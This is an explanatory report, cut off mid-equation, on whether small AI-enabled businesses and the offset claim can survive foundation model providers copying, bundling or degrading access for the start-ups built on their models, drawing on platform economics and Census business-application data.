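# Can AI-augmented entrepreneurship survive foundation model providers entering downstream markets?

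## What it means for a model provider to enter its customers' markets

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. Few companies can afford to train one. Those that do, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sell other businesses access to their models and also sell their own products that run on them, such as the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. AI-augmented entrepreneurship means starting and running a business with AI doing work that would otherwise take employees or hired specialists. Some people expect such businesses to make up for the jobs that AI eliminates, which this report calls the offset claim. But the companies that sell access to the models also compete with some of their customers.

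### How an application developer works

An application developer is a business whose product runs on a model it rents from a provider. Building a model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026, *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*), so the developer pays to use a provider's model through an API, an interface that carries requests from the developer's software to the model and returns the results.

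An imaginary start-up checks leases for property managers. When a manager uploads a lease, the start-up's software adds instructions, comparable clauses from its own collection of past leases and a summary of the local rules, then sends everything to the model. The model returns a list of unusual clauses, which the software displays beside the lease and saves for later. The start-up supplies the software, the data and perhaps phone support, and the property manager may never learn which company's model analyzed the lease.

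The start-up pays the provider for each token it uses, with separate prices for input and output. OpenAI defines tokens as small units of information that its models process and generate. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If reviewing one lease takes 20,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, it costs 16 cents plus 8 cents, or 24 cents. A customer who pays $20 a month and checks 60 leases therefore costs the start-up $14.40 in model fees, which leaves $5.60 for everything else. Anthropic's previous model, Fable 5.1, cost $10 and $50 per million, the same as the prices on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page. At those rates, the same customer would cost $18 and leave $2. A single pricing decision by the provider can therefore nearly triple the start-up's margin on a heavy user or remove most of it.

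People in the industry call products like this "wrappers". In *AI Neutrality*, a proposal for rules on how providers treat their customers, Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) argue that the word reveals the products' dependence, since without the model there is nothing inside. These products do need some model, but it is less clear that they need a particular one. Windsurf, the coding tool at the centre of their case study, let users pick from more than 20 models, including ones from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. Using several providers at once, or multi-homing, is the developer's main protection against any one of them. But there are few top providers to choose from. Ramzanali and Rajan cite an analysis by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures that put Anthropic's share of spending on model APIs in 2025 at 40%, OpenAI's at 27% and Google's at 21%.

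### Three kinds of AI-augmented business

The lease checker stops working the moment its model does. Plenty of businesses that owe their existence to AI are not like that.

An AI-built software business uses AI to make its product but not to run it. For example, someone might use an AI coding tool to write a booking program for dog groomers and sell subscriptions to it. The program runs on an ordinary server and never sends a request to a model. The category also includes people who use AI to make websites, templates or online courses. Ramzanali and Wheeler describe "vibe coding", writing software through AI without needing to understand code, as a practice that quickly became popular in Silicon Valley in 2025. It lets founders start this kind of business even if they could not have programmed the product themselves.

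AI-assisted trades are businesses such as bakeries, dental clinics and plumbers that use AI for invoices, adverts and staff rotas. They use AI to help run the business, but their customers pay for bread, fillings and working taps.

The distinction is not always clear. If the maker of the booking program adds an assistant that answers groomers' customers by text, that part of the business now rents a model, and the maker has become an application developer. But it still matters a good deal for what a provider's entry can do.

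When a model provider enters its customers' market, application developers there face a competitor that is also their supplier. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, competes directly with Cursor, a coding app built largely on Anthropic's models. Cursor is also one of Anthropic's best customers, according to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026). Like any competitor, the provider can win a developer's users by offering something better. It can also change the price, speed or availability of the models that the developer's product is built on.

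A business that only used AI to write its software doesn't depend on a provider to keep running, but it could still lose customers. A provider seems unlikely to launch a booking product for dog groomers, because the market is small. The likelier threat is that a general assistant becomes good enough to make a booking page when a groomer asks for one, so that the provider enters the market without deciding to. Rival founders are also a threat, because they can buy the same tool that let one person write the program in a weekend. It is hard to say how much of this counts as entry and how much is just a fall in the price of software.

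When a model provider such as OpenAI starts selling office software, most AI-assisted trades benefit or are little affected. They have more tools to choose from, and the provider isn't trying to compete with them for work such as plumbing. They still face the usual risks of subscribing to software, such as price rises and outages. The exceptions are trades that produce text or calculations. A bookkeeper or translator may use AI for administration and also lose clients to it.

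The offset claim covers all of these businesses. A job in a bakery counts towards it as much as a job in a software start-up, and the record business applications that its proponents cite cover every kind of firm. The fear of copying mainly concerns application developers and AI-built software businesses. So even very strong evidence that providers drive out the start-ups built on their models would not refute the offset claim on its own, and a boom in bakeries would not show that lease checkers are safe from copying. How much copying matters for jobs depends on how many of the hoped-for jobs would be in exposed firms.

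### Where the word "sherlocking" comes from

This fear is older than the AI industry. Apple began shipping a search tool called Sherlock with the Macintosh in 1998. In November 2001 a small company, Karelia Software, released Watson, a program that fetched information such as stock quotes, telephone listings and film times from the internet and showed it in a Mac window. Karelia Software's *Release of Watson + APIs using NSBundle* (2001), the launch announcement, compared Watson to Sherlock because both saved users from having to open a web browser. Karelia Software's later *Watson Product FAQ* described Watson as inspired by Sherlock and meant as its companion.

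In 2002 Apple released Sherlock 3 as part of its operating system. Earlier versions of Sherlock were search tools, but this one offered the same kind of web services as Watson, a Karelia product that Apple had recently named the year's most innovative for Mac OS X. Nearly everything Sherlock 3 did, from film listings and eBay auctions to translation, was already in Watson, and Karelia complained that many of the individual tools behaved remarkably like its own. Some users assumed that Apple had bought Watson and sent congratulations. In The Mac Observer's *Watson Developer Speaks Out Against Apple; Plans Port To Windows*, Watson's creator, Dan Wood, asked why, out of hundreds of possible services, Apple "had to overlap Watson completely".

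Developers have called this "sherlocking" ever since. WBUR's *Apple just made your app obsolete?* used the word for new Apple features that duplicate the services of other companies' apps. TidBITS's *House Judiciary Subcommittee* noted that by 2020 the word had appeared in a congressional antitrust report.

Developers usually tell a simplified version of this story. Gruber (2006), who writes about Apple, reported that Wood later admitted Apple had told him about Sherlock 3 in advance and offered him a job on the Sherlock team, which he turned down. Karelia kept selling Watson for about two years after Sherlock 3 came out, insisting that Apple's version was slower and less capable. It ended the Mac version in October 2004 after agreeing to let Sun Microsystems have the technology. Apple's free alternative may have made that deal more attractive, but Karelia said its reason was that a large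 company could bring Watson to more kinds of computer. Karelia's next product was a web page editor called Sandvox, which Gruber noted also seemed about to compete with an Apple program, iWeb.

### How a platform owner can hurt its complementors, and how it can help them

Economists would call Apple a platform owner, a company that runs a system on which other firms build or sell, and Karelia a complementor, an independent firm whose product depends on that system. A model provider is also a platform owner, but it controls an input that developers buy with every request, and it usually has no say over how they reach their customers. Apple's strongest hold on iPhone developers, according to the U.S. House antitrust subcommittee in 2020, was its control of distribution, since the App Store was the only way to get software onto the phone.

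The term "sherlocking" comes from the harm done when a platform owner copies a product. The owner can copy a successful product just by looking at it, or it can use what it learns as the product's host or supplier. Ramzanali and Rajan list copycat products made from customer data among the abuses that could emerge in the market for models, based on what has happened in neighbouring markets.

Bundling makes a copy much more dangerous to the company that made the original. Clue, a period-tracking app, made money from subscriptions and services. In 2019 Apple prepared to add period and fertility prediction to its own Health app, which, according to the Daily Herald's *How Apple uses its App Store to copy the best ideas*, was free and came installed on every iPhone. Google is similarly bundling its Gemini models with search and Gmail.

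Self-preferencing means giving one's own products better placement or terms than rivals get. Early in the Covid pandemic, Amazon stopped shipping non-essential goods from its warehouses, though it kept shipping some non-essential items of its own. Independent sellers who relied on those warehouses could not send in new stock. The House subcommittee recorded that Amazon admitted favouring its own products for a time but said this was unintentional.

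Degrading access is harder to spot. A supplier can slow or ration a rival's service, or put the rival at the back of the queue. Ramzanali and Rajan cite a Federal Trade Commission investigation which found that a large cloud company had pushed a start-up down the queue for advanced chips to serve a partner, a big model developer. A supplier can also use price to weaken a rival. The lease checker cannot charge its heavy user less than $14.40 without losing money, but a provider with its own lease checker can, as long as running the model costs it less than the API price. Antitrust lawyers call it foreclosure when a supplier weakens downstream rivals by denying, degrading or overpricing an input they need.

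The bluntest method is to cut off a customer's access. In June 2025, after press reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week's notice that it would lose direct access to several Claude models.

An AI-built software business faces only some of this. A provider can copy the booking program and bundle the copy with a chatbot subscription, but the only supply it can ration or withdraw is the coding tool the owner uses to update the program. Another company's tool can usually replace it.

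Platforms also greatly benefit complementors, which is why so many firms join them. *The Complementor's Dilemma*, by Liu, Hummel and colleagues, describes a platform as making innovation cheaper, growth faster and entry less risky. Its case is Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, which grew from 0.75 million users in 2016 to 208 million in September 2018. More than 56% of its users first downloaded it because friends had shared its videos on the older networks WeChat and Weibo. By 2018 those networks were blocking its videos, and Douyin withstood this only because it had built its own audience and social features. Liu and colleagues stress that complementors rarely escape their dependence on a platform in this way.

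Better tools are the most direct benefit. A study commissioned by Apple and cited by the House subcommittee argued that developers' fees and commissions pay for app review, software kits and programming interfaces. Apple had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the tools exist and developers use them. With AI, the tool is the model itself, so the lease checker improves whenever the provider releases a better one.

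A platform owner's entry can even help the firms it competes with. AppleInsider's *Apple strikes again* observes that an Apple version raises the profile of the whole category, so that people who had never thought of tracking their sleep, for example, start looking for an app that does it well. Zhu and Wen's *Threat of Platform-Owner Entry and Complementor Responses* (2021) found that Android developers facing the threat of Google's entry shifted their efforts elsewhere. That may have pushed them into less lucrative areas, but it may also have kept them from writing redundant apps, and Zhu and Wen call the overall effect on welfare ambiguous. Zhu's earlier survey of the research, *Friends or foes?* (2019), concluded that platform owners enter for more reasons than to capture their complementors' profits, and that the effects vary.

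### Measuring the effect on firms and on jobs

To learn whether entry hurt anyone, a researcher needs to estimate what would have happened without it. *Does Platform Owners Entry Crowd Out Innovation* (2016), for example, treats Google's launch of its Photos app as a quasi-experiment, an event that the researchers did not arrange but can analyse somewhat as if they had. The usual method for such cases is difference-in-differences, which takes the change in a group the event affected and subtracts the change over the same period in a similar group it did not affect. If photo apps' average monthly revenue falls from $100 to $80 after the launch while that of comparable music apps falls from $100 to $90, the estimated effect is a loss of $10, because photo apps would probably have lost the other $10 anyway. This estimate assumes that revenue in both groups would have followed the same trend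 without the launch. If photo apps' revenue was already falling faster than music apps', the estimate will wrongly attribute to the launch a decline that had other causes.

The choice of outcome matters as much as the method. New firms may appear in large numbers but close within a year, or they may last but never hire. The offset claim depends heavily on how many are employer firms, which have at least one paid employee, rather than owners working alone. Suppose 100 people lose their jobs to AI and 25 of them start businesses. If all 25 work alone, they have replaced 25 jobs. To replace all 100, each business must employ three people besides its founder and stay open long enough for those jobs to matter.

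### Three positions

Optimists hold that AI makes starting and running a business so cheap that new small firms, in software and other industries, will provide work for a large share of the workers AI displaces. Pessimists hold that model providers will take the most profitable markets because they control an input their rivals need, leaving independent firms with markets too small to interest the providers. Others hold that independent businesses can keep their place if they have something a provider cannot easily reproduce, such as private data, customers' trust or in-person work, and can switch to another model if their supplier acts against their interests.

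## The case that new small businesses will absorb displaced workers

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo Global Management, made the optimistic case in March 2026. He wrote that the many companies Americans are founding will create jobs as they grow, and that AI is therefore likely to strengthen the US labour market. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI may be helping more people start their own businesses*, reported both this prediction and the doubts of Andy Tang, a venture capitalist who said the start-ups he had talked to were cutting their engineering teams by a third on average.

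Michael Normyle, an economist at Nasdaq, offers a more modest version of this argument. In an August 2026 interview for Praissman and Normyle's *The One-Person Business Boom* (2026), he called new one-person businesses a possible "overlooked channel" through which AI could support the labour market. He suggested that people who lose their jobs in a recession might go to work for themselves, which could make downturns shorter and shallower. He also thought it was too early to say much about AI's effect on employment. Unlike Slok's version, which needs founders to hire, Normyle's can work even if most founders never do, provided their businesses give them a living.

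Bill Gross, co-founder of the start-up incubator Idealab, also thinks AI may fill the American workforce with one-person companies, as Pringle (2026) reported in *U.S. labor force may resemble China's army of one-man companies*. Officials tend to be vaguer. According to Liu's *AI reshapes global labor market, opens new paths to entrepreneurship* (2026), participants at the IMF and World Bank meetings in October 2026 argued that AI gives more people a way into business. Thailand's finance minister, Ekniti Nitithanprapas, described an AI assistant that helps nearly a million small merchants manage their stock and work out their profits. That may keep some existing shopkeepers in business, but it doesn't show that displaced workers can start new businesses.

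Sam Altman of OpenAI said in 2024 that technology CEOs in a group chat he belonged to were betting on how soon someone working alone would build a billion-dollar company. Nolan (2026) recounts the bet in *Solo founders are using AI to do the work of entire teams*, an article featuring many people with similar ambitions. Such a company would do almost nothing to support the claim that new small businesses will absorb displaced workers, because it would employ only its founder.

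### From cheaper founding to more jobs

The argument starts with the lower cost of starting a business. Slok, quoted in Korea Daily's *AI Lowers Barriers to Entrepreneurship*, says people can now use AI to write business plans and do work that used to take several employees, which makes it easier for experts in consulting, finance and law to leave and set up on their own. Normyle gives the example of a founder who would once have had to hire one or two people and can now pay $200 a month for an AI subscription instead.

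Suppose a business idea would bring in $80,000 a year before staff costs. If it needs one employee at $50,000, the would-be founder is left with $30,000 and will probably stay in her current job. If a $2,400 AI subscription can do the employee's work, she is left with $77,600 and might well quit. Normyle calls her the marginal entrepreneur, someone whose idea becomes worth pursuing only when costs fall.

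Dana Snyder, who runs a consultancy for nonprofits and has no technical background, used AI coding tools to build software that guides charities through setting up a monthly giving programme. It took her six months, and she is still the only full-time employee. She is targeting the roughly 93% of US nonprofits that are too small to afford a human consultant. Selling to customers who were buying nothing before doesn't take money away from other consultants, so if most AI-enabled businesses were like hers, nearly all the work they created would be new.

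Haltiwanger, Jarmin and Miranda (2013), in *Who Creates Jobs?*, used Census Bureau records to examine the popular belief that small businesses create most American jobs. They found that small firms did not grow systematically faster than large firms of the same age. Start-ups and young firms account for a large share of job creation, partly because a firm in its first year had no staff the year before and can only add jobs, while older firms hire and lay off at the same time. People had credited small firms with this job creation because young firms are usually small. Many young firms also close, but the survivors tend to grow quickly.

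So if AI produces more young firms, it ought to produce more jobs. The weakness in this argument is that the firms in those records hired people because they had to. J.P. Eggers, a professor of entrepreneurship at New York University, told Nolan that 15 or 20 years ago a company in its first year had seven to nine employees, but that two or three years ago it had only three or four. At those sizes, it takes about twice as many new companies to provide the same number of first-year jobs. Most of that decline happened before ChatGPT, so AI can't be the main cause, but AI seems unlikely to reverse it.

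Optimists can reasonably reply that a company with few employees may still create jobs that would not otherwise exist. TurboAI, which turns lecture notes into flashcards and quizzes, makes about $1 million a month with 13 employees. Its co-founder Rudy Arora told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a few years earlier it would have taken more than 100. But Arora and his partner started the company as students with less than $300, and they could not have founded one that needed 100 staff. Without AI, they may well have created no jobs. TurboAI's smaller staff means lost jobs only if someone else would have built the product with more people, or if TurboAI takes customers from a company that did.

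Some evidence also suggests that AI helps small firms hire after they open. *Small Businesses Using AI Are Hiring More, Not Less* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that very small businesses that adopted AI increased their headcount faster than comparable businesses that had not, with a 10% boost for the smallest. Owners who already plan to expand may be the most likely to buy new software, so some of that gap could reflect their plans rather than the effect of AI. Still, the result supports the optimists' case, and it applies to bakeries and plumbers as much as to software companies.

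### What the business application counts show

The evidence that more people are starting businesses comes mostly from one source, the Census Bureau's monthly count of business applications. An application here is a request to the tax authorities for an Employer Identification Number, which is a tax ID for a business. Despite the name, owners with no employees can get one too. The Bureau leaves out requests for things like trusts and estates, then picks out the applicants who look likely to hire. Duprey (2026), in *Americans Just Filed 500,000 New Business Applications for the 7th Straight Month*, gives the counts for October 2026:

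| Group | What it covers | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All applications | Requests for a tax ID, with some exclusions | 501,609 |
| High-propensity applications | Applicants with traits that often lead to a payroll, such as being a corporation or being in food service | 144,314 |
| Applications with planned wages | High-propensity applicants who gave a date for first paying wages | 34,131 |
| Projected employer firms | Applicants that the Bureau expects to start paying employees within four quarters | 27,867 |

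Business applications in October were unusually high, about 70% above the 2018–2019 monthly average of 292,344, even after a 6% fall from September. The expected number of new employers is much less unusual. The Bureau expects about one applicant in 18 to become an employer firm within a year.

Nasdaq's research institute published an analysis of these data in June 2026. Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom* reports its main finding, that applications from one-person firms had risen more than 20% since early 2025, while applications from companies likely to hire had stayed largely flat. By August, Normyle put the increase at about 90,000 more applications a month than in early 2025.

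Nasdaq attributes the rise in business applications to AI because of its timing and the industries involved. The rise began around when reasoning models and AI coding agents arrived, and nearly half of it came from industries that use AI heavily, such as technology, finance and professional services. In the Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, February 2026* (2026), information, finance and professional services made up about 21% of all applications. If Nasdaq's group is not much wider than those three, its share of the growth was more than twice its share of applications, which points towards AI. More than half of the growth came from other industries, however, and needs another explanation.

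Another explanation is that, as Axios notes, changes in tax policy pushed people who sell on sites like Etsy and eBay to register as businesses, which adds applications without adding activity. Retail applications certainly move in ways that have little to do with AI. Between January and February 2026, they fell by almost 30%, a larger drop in number than the fall in total applications. Worry about the economy is another explanation. Duprey points out that consumer confidence was very low in October while unemployment was only 4.1%, and thinks many applicants have jobs and are building a cheap backup income.

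Wink (2026), in *As more Americans start businesses, fewer are building companies*, imagines a home health aide who gets a tax ID to see private clients at weekends. She keeps her agency job and plans to hire nobody, but she counts as one application, the same as a founder who intends to employ 50 people. Wink reports that solo filings have more than doubled since 2019, while full-time business owners have held steady at about 6.1% of working Americans. That steady share counts against the modest version of the offset claim, because it should be rising if large numbers of people were already replacing lost jobs with businesses of their own. However, AI may not have displaced enough people yet for the effect to show.

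The effect so far is fairly small, even on the most generous reading. Normyle's extra 90,000 applications a month would come to about 1.1 million a year. If every one became a full-time living for one person, that would equal about 0.7% of the 160 million employees in the US.

### Applications from firms likely to hire

High-propensity applications matter most for Slok's version of the case, and their growth rate depends a good deal on the starting month. The Bank of America Institute found that they were 15.1% higher in January 2026 than a year earlier, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. But in FRED's *High-Propensity Business Applications* (2026), the monthly series on the St. Louis Federal Reserve's data site, January 2025 was the weakest month since December 2020, so the increase is weak evidence of a coming hiring boom. By October 2026, the gain on a year earlier was 3%.

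Yearly averages are steadier. High-propensity applications, those from businesses likely to hire, averaged about 143,000 a month in 2022, the year ChatGPT launched, then 153,000 in 2023, 139,000 in 2025 and 147,000 in the first ten months of 2026. Total applications have risen 24% since ChatGPT's launch, according to a research note by the trading firm Citadel Securities cited in PYMNTS's *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs* (2026). High-propensity applications are well above their pre-pandemic average of 110,000 a month in 2019, but nearly all of that increase came in 2020 and 2021, before the current AI boom could have caused it.

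Wink reports that business applications with a planned date for paying wages are below their 2019 level. They fell about 11%, from 38,235 in February 2026 to 34,131 in October, in a year when total applications repeatedly passed half a million.

Optimists can fairly answer, as Normyle does, that an applicant with no plans to hire may hire later. Census figures give this some support. Of the people who applied in February 2026, the Bureau projected that 28,994 would have a payroll within four quarters and 39,399 within eight, an increase of more than a third. Founders who use AI to delay their first hire would appear later in the payroll figures.

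The projected new employers might never appear, and the projections can't show whether they will. As of March 2026, the Census Bureau could count actual employer firms only for people who had applied by December 2022. Every later figure comes from a statistical model that estimates how likely each application is to become an employer. If founders now hire less often than similar founders used to, the model will overstate the number of new employers until payroll records catch up. Studies that compare industries more and less exposed to AI since ChatGPT are better evidence on jobs because they get closer to cause and effect.

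A business application also doesn't indicate how long the business will last. For companies that build on a foundation model, survival depends partly on whether the model's provider decides to compete with them.

### Whether founding still pays if a provider enters

Someone deciding whether to start the lease checker has to weigh the setup cost against the business's value, given that a model provider might launch its own version. Suppose the business would earn a profit of P a year after the founder pays herself what she could earn in another job. She discounts future money at a rate r, because a dollar next year is worth less to her than a dollar now. Each year there is a chance h that a provider enters, after which she keeps a fraction k of her profit.

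A steady income of kP a year is worth kP/r today, so that is what the business is worth once a provider has entered. Before then it has some higher value, V. To be worth V, the business has to give its owner a return of r on that value, made up of the year's profit and the risk of dropping from V to kP/r:

rV = P + h(kP/r − V)

Solving for V gives:

V = P/(r + h) + [h/(r + h)] × kP/r

The first part is the value of full profits until a provider enters. The second is the value of the smaller profits afterwards, discounted because they start later. The formula treats h as a continuous risk, so h = 30% means about a 26% chance of entry in any one year and an average wait of a little over three years.

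Suppose a business earns $100,000 a year (P) and the discount rate is 10% (r). With no threat of entry, it is worth $1,000,000. If the chance of entry is 30% a year (h) and the business keeps 20% of its profit after entry (k), the profits before entry are worth $250,000 and the profits after entry are worth 0.75 × $200,000 = $150,000. The business is then worth $400,000, which is 60% less than it would be with no threat.

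Suppose the business would have cost $500,000 to start before AI. Founding it would have gained $500,000 with no threat of entry but lost $100,000 with the threat, so it would not have been worth starting. If AI cuts the cost to $150,000, founding it gains $250,000 despite the threat. The founder would come out ahead even if the provider entered on the first day, because keeping a fifth of the profit permanently is worth $200,000. Founding loses money only if entry is both likely and nearly total. If the provider would take all the profit, h would have to be above about 57% for founding to lose money.

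A boom in business applications can therefore happen alongside a real threat from providers, so the number of new firms is a poor guide to how much damage providers are doing. Each founder in the example is $250,000 worse off than she would have been with the old costs and no threat, but she still starts the business, and the Census Bureau counts her. If the threat were bigger or costs had fallen less, she would not start it. This seems to have happened in the app stores, where fewer new apps appeared after some of Apple's launches.

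But $100,000 is probably too high for P, because the tools that cut this founder's costs also cut everyone else's, and rivals will enter the market as long as founding looks profitable. With these values of r, h and k, the business is worth four times its yearly profit, so it stops being worth founding once competition pushes P below $37,500.

Her decision also depends on what she could earn as an employee. Suppose the business would bring in $120,000 a year before she pays herself. If she could earn $110,000 in a job, P is $10,000, the business is worth $40,000 and she stays where she is. If AI has eliminated that job and her best alternative pays $60,000, P rises to $60,000, the business is worth $240,000 and she goes ahead, even though the business itself is no better. Job losses from AI can therefore produce founders, which helps the offset claim, but some of those founders will earn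 less than before, and the application counts don't distinguish them from people who left good jobs for better opportunities.

The same formula also covers decisions to expand, where the threat of entry does more harm. Suppose that opening a support desk with two staff would cost the founder $100,000 up front for recruitment, training and equipment, and would add $20,000 a year to her profit after wages. That extra profit is worth $200,000 without the threat, so she hires them, but only $80,000 with it, so she doesn't. AI lowered the cost of founding the business, but if it does little to lower the cost of building a team, the threat of entry can stop founders from hiring even when it doesn't stop them from starting businesses.

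Alternatively, AI may do the support work itself, in which case the two jobs disappear whether or not a provider enters the market. Either way, total employment depends on how many more people become founders. For example, 100 firms with one founder and three employees each provide 400 jobs. If AI leads to one-person firms instead, matching that total would take 400 founders, and their firms would need to last as long as the larger ones.

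## The case that model providers will take the most profitable markets

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), thinks a company like Anthropic could end up outspending all the businesses that build on its models combined. On the Latent Space podcast in February 2026 (*Bitter Lessons in Venture vs Growth*), he said the company raises money, trains a better model with it, and uses the resulting growth to raise perhaps three times as much in the next round. If it can keep doing this, it will eventually have enough money to take those businesses' markets.

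Big companies have always had more money than small ones, but Casado says they used to have trouble spending it quickly, because software engineering is slow however much a company spends. A model company can spend the money on training instead, and a team of 10 or 20 people can then release a better model within a year.

Casado was describing one of two possible futures. In the other, rivals soon catch up with each new model and software keeps splitting into new categories, which leaves room for many companies. He said nobody knows which will happen, and his own investments don't settle the question. 20VC's *Martin Casado on Anthropic vs OpenAI* (2025) credits him with leading a16z's investment in Cursor, the coding app that competes with Claude Code. SpaceX later bought Cursor, in what Newcomer called "the biggest M&A exit of all time". Cursor's investors did very well, but Cursor now belongs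 to a company that makes its own model.

Ramzanali and Wheeler worry more about control than about money. Nine in ten companies in the summer 2025 group at Y Combinator, a start-up incubator, had built their business around AI from the beginning, and nearly all of them depended on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google for their models. Ramzanali and Wheeler accept that those three make applications, but object to a supplier using its control over price, speed, quality and customer data against the businesses it competes with. In *The Inference Bottleneck*, Besanson (2026) works out mathematically when a supplier would profit from doing so.

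### Why providers would want these markets

Selling access to models may not bring in enough to cover what providers have spent. In their July 2026 essay *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur put the expected investment in AI infrastructure at $4 trillion to $8 trillion by the early 2030s. To earn that back over five years at a net margin of 5%, which is more than airlines usually make, the industry would need revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion a year. The higher figure is about a quarter of the world's annual output. J.P. Morgan, cited by Brookings, estimates that a 10% return on about $5 trillion would require only $650 billion in revenue a year. That return is $500 billion, so the estimate works only if more than three-quarters of the revenue is profit.

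Narayanan and Kapur doubt that anyone can earn such margins by selling access to models, because of the Bertrand paradox. If two companies sell the same thing and customers can switch freely, each can win the other's customers by charging slightly less, so they undercut each other until the price falls to the cost of producing one more unit. Models come unusually close to meeting these conditions. At least three companies make models that perform about equally well, buyers can compare them on public benchmarks, and software that sends requests to any provider makes switching easy.

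Model prices have recently fallen. In July 2026, Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese company Moonshot all released competitive models within eight days, according to Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment*. SpaceX's Grok 4.5 cost less than half as much as Anthropic's Opus 4.8. In *A Change in AI Strategy*, the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut the price of its Luna model by more than 80% by October, and that model prices had fallen 41% while use had grown 50%. If the last two figures cover the same period and the same models, revenue fell by more than a tenth.

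Prices don't always fall, however. In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 at twice the API price of its predecessor (Willison, 2026, *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*). Narayanan and Kapur think providers can charge more while computing capacity is scarce, but that the shortage will end.

Finished products are easier to profit from than models because they are harder to replace. A company that has used one for a year has its documents and past conversations stored there, and its staff are used to it. Enterprise software companies have kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades, partly because switching is difficult for customers. Brookings quotes the investor Paul Kedrosky as saying that "applications become the margin layer". A provider therefore has a reason to sell the lease checker itself as well as the model it runs on.

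Willison describes the change as cutting out the middlemen. In August 2025, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, reportedly brought in $1.2 billion of Anthropic's $4 billion in annual revenue. Each programmer who moves from either one to Claude Code becomes Anthropic's direct customer. In May 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, told Big Technology that products played a much bigger role at Anthropic than a year earlier.

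Narayanan and Kapur's most speculative example is the "digital worker", an AI agent that would replace an employee. Providers selling these would compete for the money that employers spend on wages, which is far more than they spend on software. They would also compete with bookkeepers, translators and consultants who never rented a model, so digital workers matter more to the offset claim than the copying of apps does. But Narayanan and Kapur expect companies to resist, because an agent that held so much of a company's knowledge would be almost impossible to replace.

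OpenAI and Anthropic may lose these markets to Google and Microsoft, which can add AI to software that people already use. That would hardly help a small start-up, since a free lease checker in Microsoft Word would hurt it as much as one in ChatGPT.

### Copying what sells

A provider has to count each customer's tokens to bill for them, so it knows which customers are growing. "I know what everybody is using," Casado said, imagining himself as the owner of such a business. If the lease checker's monthly bill went from $500 to $50,000, its provider would know there was demand for checking leases.

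Economists studied this problem on retail platforms before ChatGPT. Jiang, Jerath and Srinivasan (2011), in *Firm strategies in the "mid tail" of platform-based retailing*, noted that Amazon tends to sell the most popular products itself and leave the rest to independent sellers. In their model, the platform can't tell in advance which moderately popular products are worth selling itself, so it lets independent sellers try them and watches their early sales. A seller with a promising product may therefore deliberately give worse service to keep its sales low and avoid the platform's attention.

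*Insider Imitation* (Madsen and Vellodi, 2025) examines how copying affects a founder's decision to create a product. In the model, the founder pays to develop the product without knowing how well it will sell. Once it is on sale, the platform can see the demand and pay a fixed cost to make its own version. The platform also earns money from the founder's sales, so it doesn't want to deter founders, and it announces in advance which products it will copy. Its most profitable rule is to immediately copy every product above a certain level of demand and never copy the others, because copying a poor seller costs as much as copying a hit but brings in much less.

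Under this rule, providers leave most founders alone, but the rule can still deter them from starting. Suppose a product costs $50,000 to develop and has a one-in-ten chance of earning $500,000 and a nine-in-ten chance of earning $20,000. On average it earns $68,000, so it is worth trying. If the platform copies only the hits and leaves the founder $100,000 from each, the average falls to $28,000 and she doesn't start, even though the platform would copy her product only one time in ten. The earlier valuation of the lease checker assumed the same chance of entry however well the business did. If providers enter only the most successful markets, that valuation is too high for a founder who is counting on a big success.

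Madsen and Vellodi also consider a ban on the platform using sellers' data. The platform could still copy products, but without the data to guide it. The ban leads to more new products in markets where a few products become enormous hits, because it protects the hits that make founding a business worthwhile. It leads to fewer where most products sell moderately well, because copying without the data earns the platform less from each founder and so gives it less reason to limit its copying to attract them. A rule that only delays the platform's access to the data does better than a ban if the delay is long enough.

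A model provider can see from token counts how much customers use a developer's product, but not what they pay, and the heaviest users may be the least profitable. This could make copying less likely than on the platform Madsen and Vellodi describe. However, they assume that the platform keeps to the rule it announced. A provider that hasn't committed to a rule can decide whether to copy a product after seeing it succeed, which could make copying more likely.

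### Stealing rivals' customers or keeping their API fees

A provider can also undercut rivals on price alone. Willison calculated that a month of his Claude Code use would have cost about $1,200 at API prices, but his subscription cost $100. By then, large companies were paying API prices for Claude Code, so the discount gave Anthropic an advantage mainly with individual users.

In Besanson's model, one provider sells access to several rival developers and also competes with them for customers. It sets the quality of service separately for its own product and for its rivals. Quality covers speed, limits on how much text a developer can send, and access to features. The values below are made up for illustration.

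| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| q_U | Quality of service the provider gives its own product, from 0 to 1 | To find |
| q_i | Quality of service it gives each rival, from 0 to 1 | To find |
| α | Share of a product's quality that comes from the model, not the developer's own work | 0.75 |
| m_U | Provider's profit margin on each customer of its own product | 0.8 |
| s_U | Market share of the provider's product | 0.3 |
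| s | Market share of each rival | 0.1 |
| p | Fee each rival pays for access | 0.14 |
| ρ | Probability that a rival enters the market and pays the fee | 0.7 |
| η | Percentage rise in ρ when q_i rises by 1% | 0.5 |
| γ | How steeply the cost of quality rises | 0.16 |

The provider keeps improving its own service until a further improvement costs as much as it earns. A better service makes the product better in proportion to α, which wins customers, each worth m_U. In the standard demand formula that Besanson uses, the number of customers won depends on s_U(1 − s_U), which is largest when the product has half the market. The cost of a further improvement is γq_U, so the provider stops when:

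γq_U = αm_U s_U(1 − s_U)

The right-hand side is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.126. Dividing by 0.16 gives q_U of about 0.79.

Improving a rival's service brings in API fees, because more rivals enter the market when the service is better. It also costs the provider some of its own customers, who move to the improved rival. The provider balances these effects and the cost of the improvement when:

γq_i = pρη/q_i − αm_U s_U s

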